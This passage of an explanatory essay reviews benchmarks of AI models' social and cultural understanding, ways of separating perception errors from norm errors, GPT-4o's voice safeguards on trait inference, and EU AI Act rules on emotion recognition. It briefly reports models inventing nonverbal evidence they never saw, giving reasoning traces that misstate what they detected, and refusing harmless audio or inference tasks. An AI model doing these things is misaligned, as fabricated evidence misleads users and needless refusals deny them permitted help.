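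Varimalla and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. The transcription software may work less well in Mandarin, or people in China may express more of their meaning through gesture, gaze and posture. If poor transcripts are the cause, part of the apparent cultural gap comes from faulty input, and correcting the transcripts should shrink it. The results come from a single model, with a margin of error of about six points on each verdict score, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

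The transcript-only model still had to cite nonverbal evidence, so it invented some. On the American clips, this invented evidence scored 1.79, or 0.79 above the minimum. With the frames as well, the model scored 1.20 above the minimum, so it kept about two thirds of that margin without seeing anything. On the Chinese clips it kept about a tenth. The model could apparently guess from the dialogue how American television characters would look and move, perhaps because its training data covered these series or many like them. The American nonverbal scores are therefore weaker evidence that the model is using the pictures than the Chinese scores are, although GPT-5 scored different items in each condition.

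### Machine drafts and three people per country

The annotators in VideoNorms edited forms that Gemini had already filled in. People who see a plausible answer tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring, so the low rate of edits for American clips could mean that Gemini's drafts were good or just that they were persuasive. Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that independent review by three people, with many edits, reduces it. Their argument is stronger for the Chinese clips, where the annotators changed about half of the fields. Researchers could measure anchoring by planting mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the annotators leave uncorrected.

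Annotators also can't easily restore what the draft leaves out when they edit it. Gemini drafted the norms, and the dataset is meant to be correct rather than complete. If Gemini's draft overlooks a wrapped box on a side table, the form will have an entry about saying thank you but none about when to open a present, and the annotators may never think to add one.

Three people also can't represent a country. All six annotators were in their twenties and had a bachelor's degree. Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge that they treated both countries as monolithic for lack of data, which can hide strong disagreement. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) asked native Arabic annotators to rate the cultural appropriateness of AI models' replies from 1 to 5. In each of the 50 cases with the most disagreement, at least one annotator gave the reply a 1 and another gave it a 5. Most explained their ratings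 coherently but used different criteria. For a question about whether a man can marry two women at the same time, they differed over how closely to examine the religious law.

If people in Guangzhou disagree among themselves as much as they disagree with people in Rotterdam, nationality doesn't explain the disagreement, though background knowledge still may. Researchers need enough annotators in each city to compare disagreement within the cities with disagreement between them.

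### Recognition and reasoning in four regions

An earlier study, *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), introduced GD-VCR, a set of 886 questions about 328 images, mostly from films and television series in Western countries, East Asia, South Asia and Africa. A typical question is why somebody is so happy, and the answer is that they are at a wedding. Two models trained mainly on Western film stills did worse on images from the other three regions. The gap was large for weddings, religion and festivals but close to zero for parties and restaurants, which look much the same everywhere. A text-only model scored 33–37% in every region, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the difference.

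Yin and colleagues wrote 86 simpler questions about some of the same images, such as what a person is wearing, to find out whether the models failed to recognise what the images showed or failed to interpret it. The table shows how accurately one model, VisualBERT, answered both kinds of question, and how accurately people living in the UK and the US answered a separate sample of the harder ones.

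| Region | VisualBERT, recognition | VisualBERT, beyond recognition | People, beyond recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 65.2% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| South Asia | 54.4% | 52.4% | 93.0% |
| East Asia | 58.7% | 50.5% | 83.1% |
| Africa | 56.1% | 40.4% | 87.9% |

VisualBERT was 6 to 11 points less accurate outside the West on recognition questions and 14 to 26 points less accurate on the harder questions. Yin and colleagues conclude that it recognised basic facts about equally well everywhere but lacked the regional knowledge to reason about them. The results fit this conclusion, but there were only 16 to 26 recognition questions per region, so each recognition gap has a sampling error of about 15 points. The gaps were 3 to 17 points larger on the harder questions, which could easily be due to chance.

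*GD-COMET* (2023) improved scores on the same questions by giving a model written inferences based on regional common sense, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem. But British and American residents answered 83–93% of the questions correctly for every region, so most of the questions probably don't depend on customs that an outsider would get wrong. For example, a Western viewer can tell that a scene is a wedding from the crowd and the couple, even if the bride wears red.

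### Studies from 2026

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed native speakers of seven languages the same 400 still images, each with a short story and a question about how somebody in the scene feels. At least five people per language chose from 14 emotions. Their answers could depend on culture, since white lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asian viewers and a peaceful or festive evening to others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the majority's choice 41% of the time on average, ranging from 50% for English speakers to 29% for Japanese speakers.

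Using the same picture for every culture avoids the biggest weakness of VideoNorms. But Dai and colleagues kept only scenes for which AI models had predicted different emotions in different languages, so the results can't show how often cultures disagree in ordinary life. They also don't report asking annotators what they noticed in the picture. If a Japanese and a Mexican viewer chose different emotions, they may have interpreted the lanterns differently, or one may not have noticed them.

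The study also shows that the language of the prompt affects models' answers. Gemma 3 27B matched Japanese speakers' answers 30% of the time when asked in Japanese and 44% when asked in English. The models in VideoNorms received Mandarin prompts for the Chinese clips and English prompts for the American clips, so some of the difference between their verdicts on the two sets could come from the language rather than the culture.

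In *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate seeing from judging by telling models what was in the picture, rather than by comparing audiences. They collected 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ in one culturally relevant detail, such as whether a plate given as a present in Japan shows three fish or four. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. People from the relevant country labelled each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and a model had to get both labels in a pair right.

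| Input | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 18.5% | 22.7% |
| Images and written descriptions | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| Written descriptions only | 32.4% | 45.3% |

Random guessing would get both labels right about 11% of the time. Descriptions helped, so seeing was part of the problem, but even the best model failed on more than half of the pairs when working from descriptions alone. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that judging by local norms is the harder part. They also warn that the test doesn't cleanly separate seeing from judging. A description such as "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" reveals which detail matters as well as what is there. Some failures may also come from the labels, since "meaningful" and "neutral" aren't clearly distinguished.

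The results of text-only studies don't depend on what a model sees. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had rated how appropriate everyday behaviour was in written scenarios. The models underestimated how much norms differ between societies. A model with this tendency could describe the gift clip accurately and still expect hosts in Guangzhou and Rotterdam to follow much the same custom.

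No study appears to have shown the same social videos to people from several cultures and asked them to record what they saw separately from how they judged it. VideoNorms already has the clips and the form for this. Its Chinese and American annotators could complete blank forms for each other's clips, with checked subtitles and instructions about whose customs to apply. If both groups recorded the same evidence but reached different verdicts, the difference would be much easier to attribute to background knowledge.

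## Sorting model errors into failures of seeing and failures of social knowledge

Comparing viewers from two cultures can show that people bring different background knowledge to a scene, but a developer with a faulty model needs to know why it got particular questions wrong. Several research teams have sorted wrong answers by cause, and their results seem to conflict. One team attributes more than 70% of errors to social norms, while another attributes 73% to visual perception.

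### First-person clips in EgoNormia

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EGONORMIA*, tested whether models can choose socially appropriate behaviour. Their 1,853 questions are about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday activities filmed from the point of view of the person wearing the camera. In one clip, another person's boot is stuck in mud. The model has to choose what the camera wearer should do next:

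- step into the mud and help to free the boot
- keep a distance and offer encouragement
- stand on dry ground and let the person hold on for support
- take another route
- none of these.

The intended answer is to offer support from dry ground, which balances helping against the risk of getting stuck. The model chooses the best reason from another list of five and then marks every sensible action, including those that aren't the best.

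The main score counts a question as correct only if the model gets both the action and the reason right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 53.9% and people scored 92.4%. Always choosing the same option number would score 25.3%. Without the video, Gemini scored 27.8%, partly because Rezaei, Fu and colleagues had removed questions with obvious answers. Two annotators checked each remaining question, and all the annotators lived in the United States.

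Each wrong option would be right in a different version of the scene, so a model can choose it either because it misread the scene or because it doesn't know how people should act there. To write the options, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues gave a language model a description of the scene and had it write a suitable action. It then changed the scene in three ways, such as by giving the people different roles, and wrote an action to suit each new version. These became the wrong options. The prompt includes an example about walking a pet dog beside a road. The right action is to keep the dog on a leash, and one wrong option is to let the dog guide you by its harness, which would be right for a blind person with a guide dog. A model being tested could choose the harness because it has a strange idea of how to walk a pet, or because it mistook the pet for a guide dog.

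### How the errors were coded

To find out why models failed, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions. They used four categories:

- Sensibility errors: the model misjudges which actions suit the situation.
- Prioritisation errors: the model gives the wrong norm priority when norms conflict, for example by putting politeness above safety.
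- Perception errors: the model gets the visible scene wrong.
- Refusals: the model doesn't answer.

More than 70% of the errors concerned norms and fewer than 25% concerned perception. Sensibility errors were the most common type in both models. Prioritisation errors made up a larger share of Gemini's mistakes than of GPT-4o's, and an even larger share of people's. People aren't necessarily worse at ranking norms, because a group can make fewer prioritisation errors even when they are a larger share of its mistakes. For example, if GPT-4o made 60 mistakes, 12 of them about priorities, and people made 8, 4 of them about priorities, the share would be 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for people, but people would have made a third as many prioritisation errors.

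Rezaei, Fu and colleagues do not name the coders or report how often two coders agreed. Agreement matters because the categories are hard to separate. They give object recognition as their example of perception, and they list "situational misinterpretation" as a cause other than perception. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistakes a scene for a leg-press exercise and chooses to support the person's lift. If the mistake began with a misread cue, it is a perception error, even though the model recommends the wrong behaviour. Since later steps in a reasoning trace build on earlier ones, one misreading can make the later steps look like poor social judgement. The trace may also be wrong about what the model detected, as LongVA's was about tone of voice.

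Other results from the same study suggest that perception plays more than a small role. Models did worse on politeness and on making one's intentions clear than on safety, with about 10 points between the best and worst categories. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to subtle cues in faces and body language, which are "difficult to resolve". If they are right, at least some of the politeness failures are failures of perception.

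For the question about sensible actions, the score is the number of actions on both the model's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. GPT-4o scored 55.9% without the video and 59.6% with it, while people scored 85.1%. The video therefore added less than 4 points, compared with 22 points on the main score. GPT-4o may have lacked the norms needed to judge the actions, or it may have judged them from their wording and made little use of the scene.

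### Adding answers from similar scenes

If models lack knowledge of norms, supplying it should help. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues set aside half of the questions as a library. For each new clip, a program found the five library scenes with the most similar descriptions and added their correct actions to the prompt. GPT-4o's score on the remaining questions rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Actions from five randomly chosen scenes raised it to only 41.3%, so most of the gain came from using similar scenes, not just from seeing good answers.

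It is less clear that the gain came from knowledge of norms. The program supplied actions, such as taking cash when a customer holds it out, rather than stated rules. An action like that also suggests the scene is a shop, which could correct a model that had mistaken it for something else. There were about 1.7 questions per video, and the team describes splitting the questions rather than the videos, so some of the supplied actions may have come from the same clip as the test question.

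The method also raised GPT-4o's score on footage from a robot's viewpoint, but that test had only 11 questions. On the main test, GPT-4o still scored 43 points below people when given five similar examples, so the method left most of the problem unsolved.

### Three levels of question in SIV-Bench

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions instead of the errors. It contains 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, showing 14 kinds of relationship, and 5,455 questions with five options each. The questions have three levels. One covers visible content, such as actions and clothing, another covers inferred states, including emotions, intentions and relationships, and the third covers predictions of what will happen next or what would happen if something were different.

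Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% on visible content, 54% on inferred states and 60% on prediction. The lower score on inferred states could reflect failures of vision as well as reasoning, because those questions often depend on seeing something as small as a tightened jaw. Missing sound could also contribute, since removing it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance by 2.4% on inferred states but by only 0.35% on visible content.

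A language model assigned the questions to levels, and some of its assignments are debatable. One question labelled "visible content" asks what the weather is like. The answer is "cold", which viewers have to infer from thick scarves and down jackets. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "wet". It may have missed the clothes or failed to draw the obvious conclusion from them, and the question's label doesn't show which.

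Questions about relationships were often the hardest. Models frequently called a boss and an employee colleagues, and a coach and a player teammates. Kong and colleagues describe four ways in which models went wrong on these questions:

- They chose a plausible relationship that was not the main one in the scene.
- They relied on the setting or on surface language, for example by assuming that people in a classroom must be teacher and student.
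- They lacked social common sense, as when a model called two friends in different sports uniforms teammates.
- They overlooked decisive details, such as a person's age.

Overlooking someone's age is a perception error, and the classroom mistake resembles the counting errors on altered animals, in which an expectation overrode the evidence. The uniform mistake is harder to classify, because the model may not have known that players in different uniforms usually belong to different teams, or may not have detected that the uniforms differed. Choosing a secondary relationship may involve neither kind of error, since two colleagues can also be friends. Kong and colleagues give no counts for the four types, so we know that all four occur but not which is most common.

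#### The hard subset

Kong and colleagues also selected 200 hard questions and asked three people and several models to answer and explain them. People got 74.4% right, Gemini 3 Pro 45.5% and GPT-5.1 39.0%. The main text says these were the questions with the highest model error rates, but the appendix says the team chose them for their complexity and reliance on social understanding. If the team chose questions because models got them wrong, the 29-point gap between people and Gemini 3 Pro partly reflects that choice. People also got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so some may be ambiguous.

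A language model then compared the models' explanations with those of the three people. In 40–54% of failures, models emphasised secondary visual cues where people had emphasised something like a family bond or a long separation. The judging prompt treated human reasoning as the standard "even if a human's choice is incorrect", so these figures measure how the models' reasoning differed from that of three people. They don't show how often that difference caused the wrong answer.

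GPT-5.1 often declined to draw social or cultural conclusions from people's appearance, although human participants readily did so. Kong and colleagues call this "excessive caution", and it fits neither category of error. The model may have detected every relevant cue and learned the usual associations but not stated the conclusion, perhaps because of company rules on inferring personal traits. In *Melange*, where the pictures never showed enough to answer the question, the same caution would have received full marks. It is an error only if the person's appearance is good evidence for the answer, which a test has to establish for each question.

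### Why other tests blame perception

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Rezaei, Fu and colleagues. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped considerably with text and symbols, but the gains on vision were small or negligible, as one would expect if the models lacked accurate visual information from the start.

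*Humanity's Sixth Sense* falls in between. It sorts 8,573 failures from 24 models and attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something not directly shown and 5% to abstract reasoning. It defines perception broadly, including which way a person is facing and how objects line up. One of the most common causes, at 20% of failures, is misidentifying an object, a person or a role. Mistaking a doctor for a nurse may come from an assumption rather than a failure to see, unlike mistaking a cup for a bowl. The perception share therefore depends partly on how the researchers classified such cases.

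#### How the choice of questions changes the result

The mix of questions probably matters even more. Suppose a model gets 10% of visual questions wrong and 30% of questions about norms. On a test with 90 visual questions and 10 about norms, it makes 9 visual errors and 3 norm errors, so 75% of its errors are visual. On a test with 10 visual questions and 90 about norms, the same model makes 1 visual error and 27 norm errors, so 96% of its errors concern norms. A model can't make a norm error when counting mugs, but every question in EgoNormia is about what somebody ought to do.

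Developers also remove questions. Kong and colleagues gave their first set of questions to three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4o-mini, and discarded every question that all three answered correctly. At least two people then checked each remaining question, and the team kept it only if those checkers agreed on the answer.

To see what such a filter does, suppose a new model answers 400 questions about visible content and 400 about inferred states, and gets 20 and 80 of them wrong. Its accuracy is 95% on visible content and 80% on inferred states. The filter then removes 300 questions about visible content and 200 about inferred states, all of which the model answered correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining questions is 80% and 60%. The gap between the levels has grown from 15 to 20 points, although the model has made the same 100 errors.

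A new model might also slip on some of the discarded questions. *Humanity's First Exam* tests for such slips by using questions that a leading model would be surprising to see fail, and checking whether models get them right every time. The best five models were right 96–98% of the time on single tries, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every try and every variant of a question. A benchmark that discards easy questions can't detect these slips, many of which are visual.

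Kong and colleagues then added 2,359 questions written by people, 43% of the final set. They asked the writers for questions that go beyond "superficial observation", which makes the test rely more on inference.

In the text-only check, without video, sound or subtitles, five models scored 21–25% on SIV-Bench, where guessing would give 20%. This is good evidence that the questions contain few shortcuts these models can use. But the filter probably also removed questions that models could answer from general knowledge of people, much as the repair of Social-IQ 2.0 removed the benefit of such knowledge.

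#### Which errors disappear in larger models

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of failure by how much of each remains as models grow. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) used results from five families of models to estimate how much error would remain if the models and the amount of visual detail they receive kept growing. The estimated remaining error was at least 20% in 33% of the "reasoning" cases and in 20% of the "perception" cases.

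These percentages represent 5 of 15 reasoning cases and 5 of 25 perception cases. Each set of questions contributes five cases, one per family, so a single set whose errors persist in every family could account for all five in either group. The results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning errors are generally harder to remove.

### Leaning towards one answer

Some wrong answers come from how a model chooses when it is unsure. *FriendBench* is a good example because its answers are matters of fact. It uses 20-second clips of 96 pairs playing an icebreaker game, discussing questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half of the pairs already knew each other and half had just met. Since all pairs play the same game, the topic reveals little about whether they knew each other.

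The signal-detection statistics that separate discrimination from bias are sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of acquainted pairs that the observer calls acquainted, and F is the share of stranger pairs that the observer wrongly calls acquainted. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the observer leans towards answering "strangers".

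Suppose three observers each judge 100 acquainted pairs and 100 pairs of strangers.

| Observer | Acquainted pairs called acquainted | Strangers called acquainted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 65% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| C | 65 | 35 | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

Observers B and C are equally accurate for different reasons. B is about as good as A at telling the pairs apart but needs stronger evidence before answering "acquainted". C doesn't have this bias but is worse at telling the pairs apart. Telling B to answer "acquainted" more readily would improve its accuracy, but to improve, C needs to notice more or interpret what it notices better.

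The best video model in *FriendBench* resembles B. The human figures in the table come from the majority vote of the people who watched each clip.

| | Acquainted pairs correct | Strangers correct | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.2% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| Best model | 41.7% | 91.7% | 66.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |

With only 96 pairs, the difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance. The model made 32 errors, and in 28 of them it called acquainted people strangers. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it should make about 14 errors of each kind. It would avoid about half of the 28 but call about 10 more pairs of strangers acquainted. The bias therefore has a large effect on which errors the model makes and a small effect on how many. Somebody reading the model's explanations for the 28 errors might instead conclude that it overlooks signs of familiarity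 or has a mistaken idea of how friends behave.

*FriendBench* argues that models' bias towards "strangers" can't be explained by the fact that most people in the world are strangers to each other. That fact should push all models in the same direction, but the bias varies widely between them. One audio model called every pair acquainted, and another recognised 81% of acquainted pairs but only 46% of strangers.

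In the same study, the best model may have failed to use visual evidence. Individual people answered correctly about 57% of the time with sound alone and 61% with sound and picture, while the best model scored 66.7% in both conditions. The model may not detect the visible cues that help people, or it may detect them without associating them with familiarity.

### A staged diagnosis of 100 errors

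A tester can give the model information it might be missing and see whether the answer changes, instead of reading the model's explanations. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about gifts and hosts wrong. The tester first adds a correct description of each scene, such as "the host puts the wrapped box on a side table", and the model now gets 45 of the questions right. The tester then adds the relevant norm, such as "in this family, people open gifts after the guest has left", and the model gets 30 more right but still gets 25 wrong.

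Attributing 45 errors to perception and 30 to missing norms depends on the order of the two steps, because either kind of help alone might fix some errors, while others might need both. The invented results below are consistent with the figures above.

| What corrects the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| The description but not the norm | 20 |
| The norm but not the description | 25 |
| Either one alone | 25 |
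| Only both together | 5 |
| Neither | 25 |

Adding the description first corrects 20 + 25 = 45 errors, and the norm then corrects 25 + 5 = 30. Adding the norm first corrects 25 + 25 = 50, and the description then corrects 20 + 5 = 25. Norms look like the larger problem in the second order, although the errors are the same. A tester should therefore try each kind of help separately as well as together.

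Either a description or a norm could plausibly correct the same error. For example, a model that wrongly reports that a gift has been opened might choose "the host is putting it away". The description would correct this mistake, but the norm might too, because stating that this family opens gifts later makes the model more likely to choose the polite answer even if it has not taken the box into account.

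The tester also needs to ask the original questions again without the description, because models in *Humanity's First Exam* often answered a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. If asking again corrects 10 of the 100 errors, the tester can't credit the description with all 45 corrections that followed it. The added text may also confuse the model, so the tester should check whether it makes previously correct answers wrong.

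The 25 remaining errors need individual attention. Suppose people who know the custom answer the same questions:

- On nine, they disagree with the answer key or with each other, so the question may be at fault.
- On six, two norms conflict. For example, the family usually waits to open gifts, but the guest is a child who is begging the host to open this one. The model applies the stated norm and ignores the child.
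- On five, the model refuses to judge the host or gives its answer in a form that the scoring program rejects.
- On the last five, the model repeats the correct facts and norm but still answers "rude", as it does in most close cases. This looks like response bias.

More detailed images would fix none of these, and neither would a longer list of customs.

### Descriptions that contain the interpretation

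Adding a description resembles Prism, a method that Qiao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In Prism, the model under test describes an image, and a language model then answers the question from that description alone. Testers can compare how well different models perceive images by keeping the language model the same. The staged diagnosis instead supplies a correct description.

In a similar comparison for EgoNormia, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues gave models either the video or a description written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows how often each model got both the action and the reason right.

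| Model | Question only | Description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3% | 32.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not tested |

InternVL 2.5 did no better with the video than without it, but it did more than twice as well with the description. Its main problem was evidently getting information from the video frames, which the team had combined into one large image. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better with the video than with the descriptions, so the descriptions must have left out something these models used or presented it in a way they couldn't use well. The descriptions did contain useful information, since they raised o3-mini's score by 26.5 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained only 2.5 points from its own descriptions, so a tester who saw only that result would badly underestimate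 what it could do with the video.

A description can also contain too much interpretation. "The host lowers a wrapped box onto a side table" leaves the model to work out what the action means, while "The host politely saves the present for later" describes the same event but almost gives away the answer. If the second description corrects an error, the tester may record a perception error when the model had seen the box correctly but misinterpreted the host's action.

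A description can easily include social inferences by accident. When Rezaei, Fu and colleagues built their questions, they told a model to describe the action concretely and avoid emotional language. But the same prompt asked for people's roles, any relevant emotions and how formal the setting was. It also told the model to "infer the most likely relationship" between the people if this was unclear. A description that follows these instructions contains several social inferences, so using it in a staged diagnosis could hide the failures that the next stage is supposed to find.

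Testers can measure this effect by comparing two descriptions. Suppose a bare description of movements, objects and spoken words corrects 28 of the 100 errors, and a fuller one that adds roles and feelings corrects those 28 and another 17. The 28 are reasonable candidates for perception errors. For the other 17, either the model could not interpret the behaviour without the added information, or the bare description left out a cue such as a warm tone of voice. It is similarly difficult to separate noticing a smile from recognising sincerity on VideoNorms' scoring scale.

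The person who writes the bare description shouldn't know the question or the answer. Otherwise, their choice of details may reveal what matters, as it could in NormViz. But someone who doesn't know the question may leave out the wrapping paper, and then the description can't correct an error that depends on it. Having several people describe each clip independently would make such omissions less likely.

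## Product tests and law on reading people's emotions and traits

Developers and lawmakers also have to decide where a description of a person ends and an interpretation begins. A company that gets this wrong may tell an employer that somebody is angry, which is a more serious mistake than a tester misdiagnosing a model. OpenAI set one boundary for its voice product in 2024, and the European Union set another in its AI Act.

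### What a voice could settle

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the tests and safeguards for GPT-4o, a model that processes sound directly instead of through a transcript. The card sorts claims about a speaker into two categories. Ungrounded inferences concern traits that "could not be determined solely from audio content", such as race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, intelligence, eye colour or criminal history. Sensitive trait attributions concern traits that could plausibly be determined from the audio, such as accent or nationality.

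OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits. If a user asks how intelligent a speaker is, the model should refuse. If the user asks about the speaker's accent, an acceptable answer is "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

A listener needs to know how British people talk to call an accent British, so even the permitted answer depends on background knowledge. The distinction therefore isn't quite between hearing and assuming. Presumably, a voice and this knowledge can together be enough to identify an accent, whereas a voice isn't good evidence of a criminal record however much the listener knows about people.

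Some of the examples are still debatable. If a speaker mentions being a nurse, the recording does establish their occupation. Under OpenAI's separate rule on identifying speakers, GPT-4o may name someone if the words in the recording explicitly identify them, but OpenAI stated no such exception in its rule on traits.

Neither list of examples includes emotion, although OpenAI's outside testers did examine how the model perceived emotions. At a launch event about three months earlier, an OpenAI researcher had asked ChatGPT to judge his emotions from his face. According to *The prospect of ‘fully functional’ ERTs*, part of a Leiden University thesis, the answer began "Happy and cheerful with a big smile". The happiness and cheerfulness are inferences from one cue, the smile.

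#### One score for two kinds of mistake

An early version of GPT-4o gave the desired response 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. OpenAI gives a single score for both categories, so we can't tell which mistakes remained. If the test contained equal numbers of each kind of request, a model could reach 84% by refusing every request for an ungrounded inference and handling 68% of the accent and nationality questions properly. A model with those figures reversed would also score 84%, but it would judge a stranger's intelligence or religion in about a third of the cases where it should refuse. With the same split, a model that refused everything would score 50%.

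For speaker identification, OpenAI did report the two kinds of mistake separately. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and complied with 83% of those it should have complied with.

OpenAI also ran many of its tests on speech synthesized from text. It warns that such speech may not capture the intonation, background noise and overlapping talk of real use, any of which could change how the model behaves.

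In *The Model Hears You* (2025), outside researchers found that GPT-4o refused every plainly worded request to identify a speaker's gender. They used 43 synthetic voices, 23 female and 20 male, each speaking the same two sentences, one about breaking a dress code and one about rock climbing. But *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the model occasionally refused audio tasks that posed no safety risk.

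Newer models are harder to assess. The safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) have sections on disallowed content and vision, among other topics, but no separate section on ungrounded inference. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results, or may include the test under a broader heading. The 84% score, for a model released more than two years ago, appears to be the latest that OpenAI or any other laboratory has published for the two voice categories.

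### The AI Act's line between a smile and happiness

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* covers in detail the provisions on emotion in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

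The numbered recitals in the Act's preamble explain its articles. Recital 18 lists happiness, anger, embarrassment and contempt as emotions, but excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures and vocal features, such as a frown, a hand movement or a whisper, "unless they are used for identifying or inferring emotions".

The European Commission published guidelines with examples in February 2025. Noticing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is, as the trade publication Biometric Update reports. The law firm Wiggin gives an example of a banned system, one that infers that an employee is unhappy or angry with a customer. Another law firm, CMS, lists several systems outside the ban:

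- One infers emotions from written text, which isn't biometric data.
- One detects fatigue in pilots, which isn't an emotion.
- One tracks the emotions of people who phone a call centre, who are customers and not workers.
- One detects emotions in an online language course, which the guidelines treat as outside education.

The language course is an uncertain example, because the Dutch data protection authority counts distance learning as education. Whether the course counts as education may depend on who runs it.

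According to the HRD magazine article *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text but include those inferred from keystrokes. So if one system inferred from the text of an email that an employee was angry, and another inferred it from how the employee typed the same email, only the second would fall under the ban.

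The guidelines also distinguish identifying an emotion from inferring one. A system identifies an emotion by matching a face or voice with a pattern that its makers linked to that emotion in advance. It infers one through analysis, for example by using patterns learned from data. Both methods rely on an assumption that links the cue to the feeling, and they differ only in where that assumption came from, so the distinction does not separate what a system sees from what it assumes.

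#### Intentions and exceptions

The definition in Article 3(39) includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. A system that predicts from an employee's face that they are about to resign might therefore not be covered by the ban. The Dutch authority interprets the ban as covering intentions too. One example in the guidelines is a system that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent, but the guidelines don't separate the emotion from the prediction.

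The exceptions for safety and medical use are narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't count as medical use. The ban covers job interviews and school admissions. It is less clear whether it covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool that mainly transcribes meetings.

Even the word "biometric" is open to dispute. Under the EU's data protection law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The guidelines use the AI Act's broader definition, but another recital refers to the narrower one. If the narrower definition applied, a system that analysed faces but could not identify people might fall outside the ban.

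#### The law in December 2026

The ban took effect in February 2025 and is still in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it among nine prohibited practices. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law signed in July 2026, postponed some later obligations. It rolled back nothing that already applied, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Emotion recognition outside workplaces and education is classed as high-risk rather than prohibited. The rules for this class now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

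### How closely faces follow feelings

Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. One is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring. The other is that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and has limited generalisability.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) had used the same three standards in a long review of research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Reliability is how consistently people make the expected face when they have the emotion. Specificity is how consistently they don't make that face otherwise. Generalisability is whether the results hold across situations and cultures.

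One analysis in the review pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The expected facial expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and its intensity correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion. Barrett and colleagues accept that this is better than chance. People sometimes scowl when they are angry, but they usually do something else.

People can make the same faces without feeling the emotion, but most studies didn't report how often this happened. In one experiment, preschool children received a beautifully wrapped but disappointing present, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. Facing a smiling adult they didn't know, the children smiled and said thank you, but they often looked down and slumped their shoulders. In two studies of judo, only 8 of 55 winning fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed the kind of smile that supposedly signals genuine happiness.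 Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the happiness they later reported.

The missing figures for specificity matter at least as much as the low reliability. Suppose 30% of the people on a video call are happy, and 19% of those show the expected smile. If only 1% of the others show it, seeing the smile raises the probability that someone is happy from 30% to about 89%. If 19% of the others show it out of politeness, the probability stays at 30%. A system that relied on this smile would miss most of the happy people in both cases, but its positive judgements would be useful only in the first.

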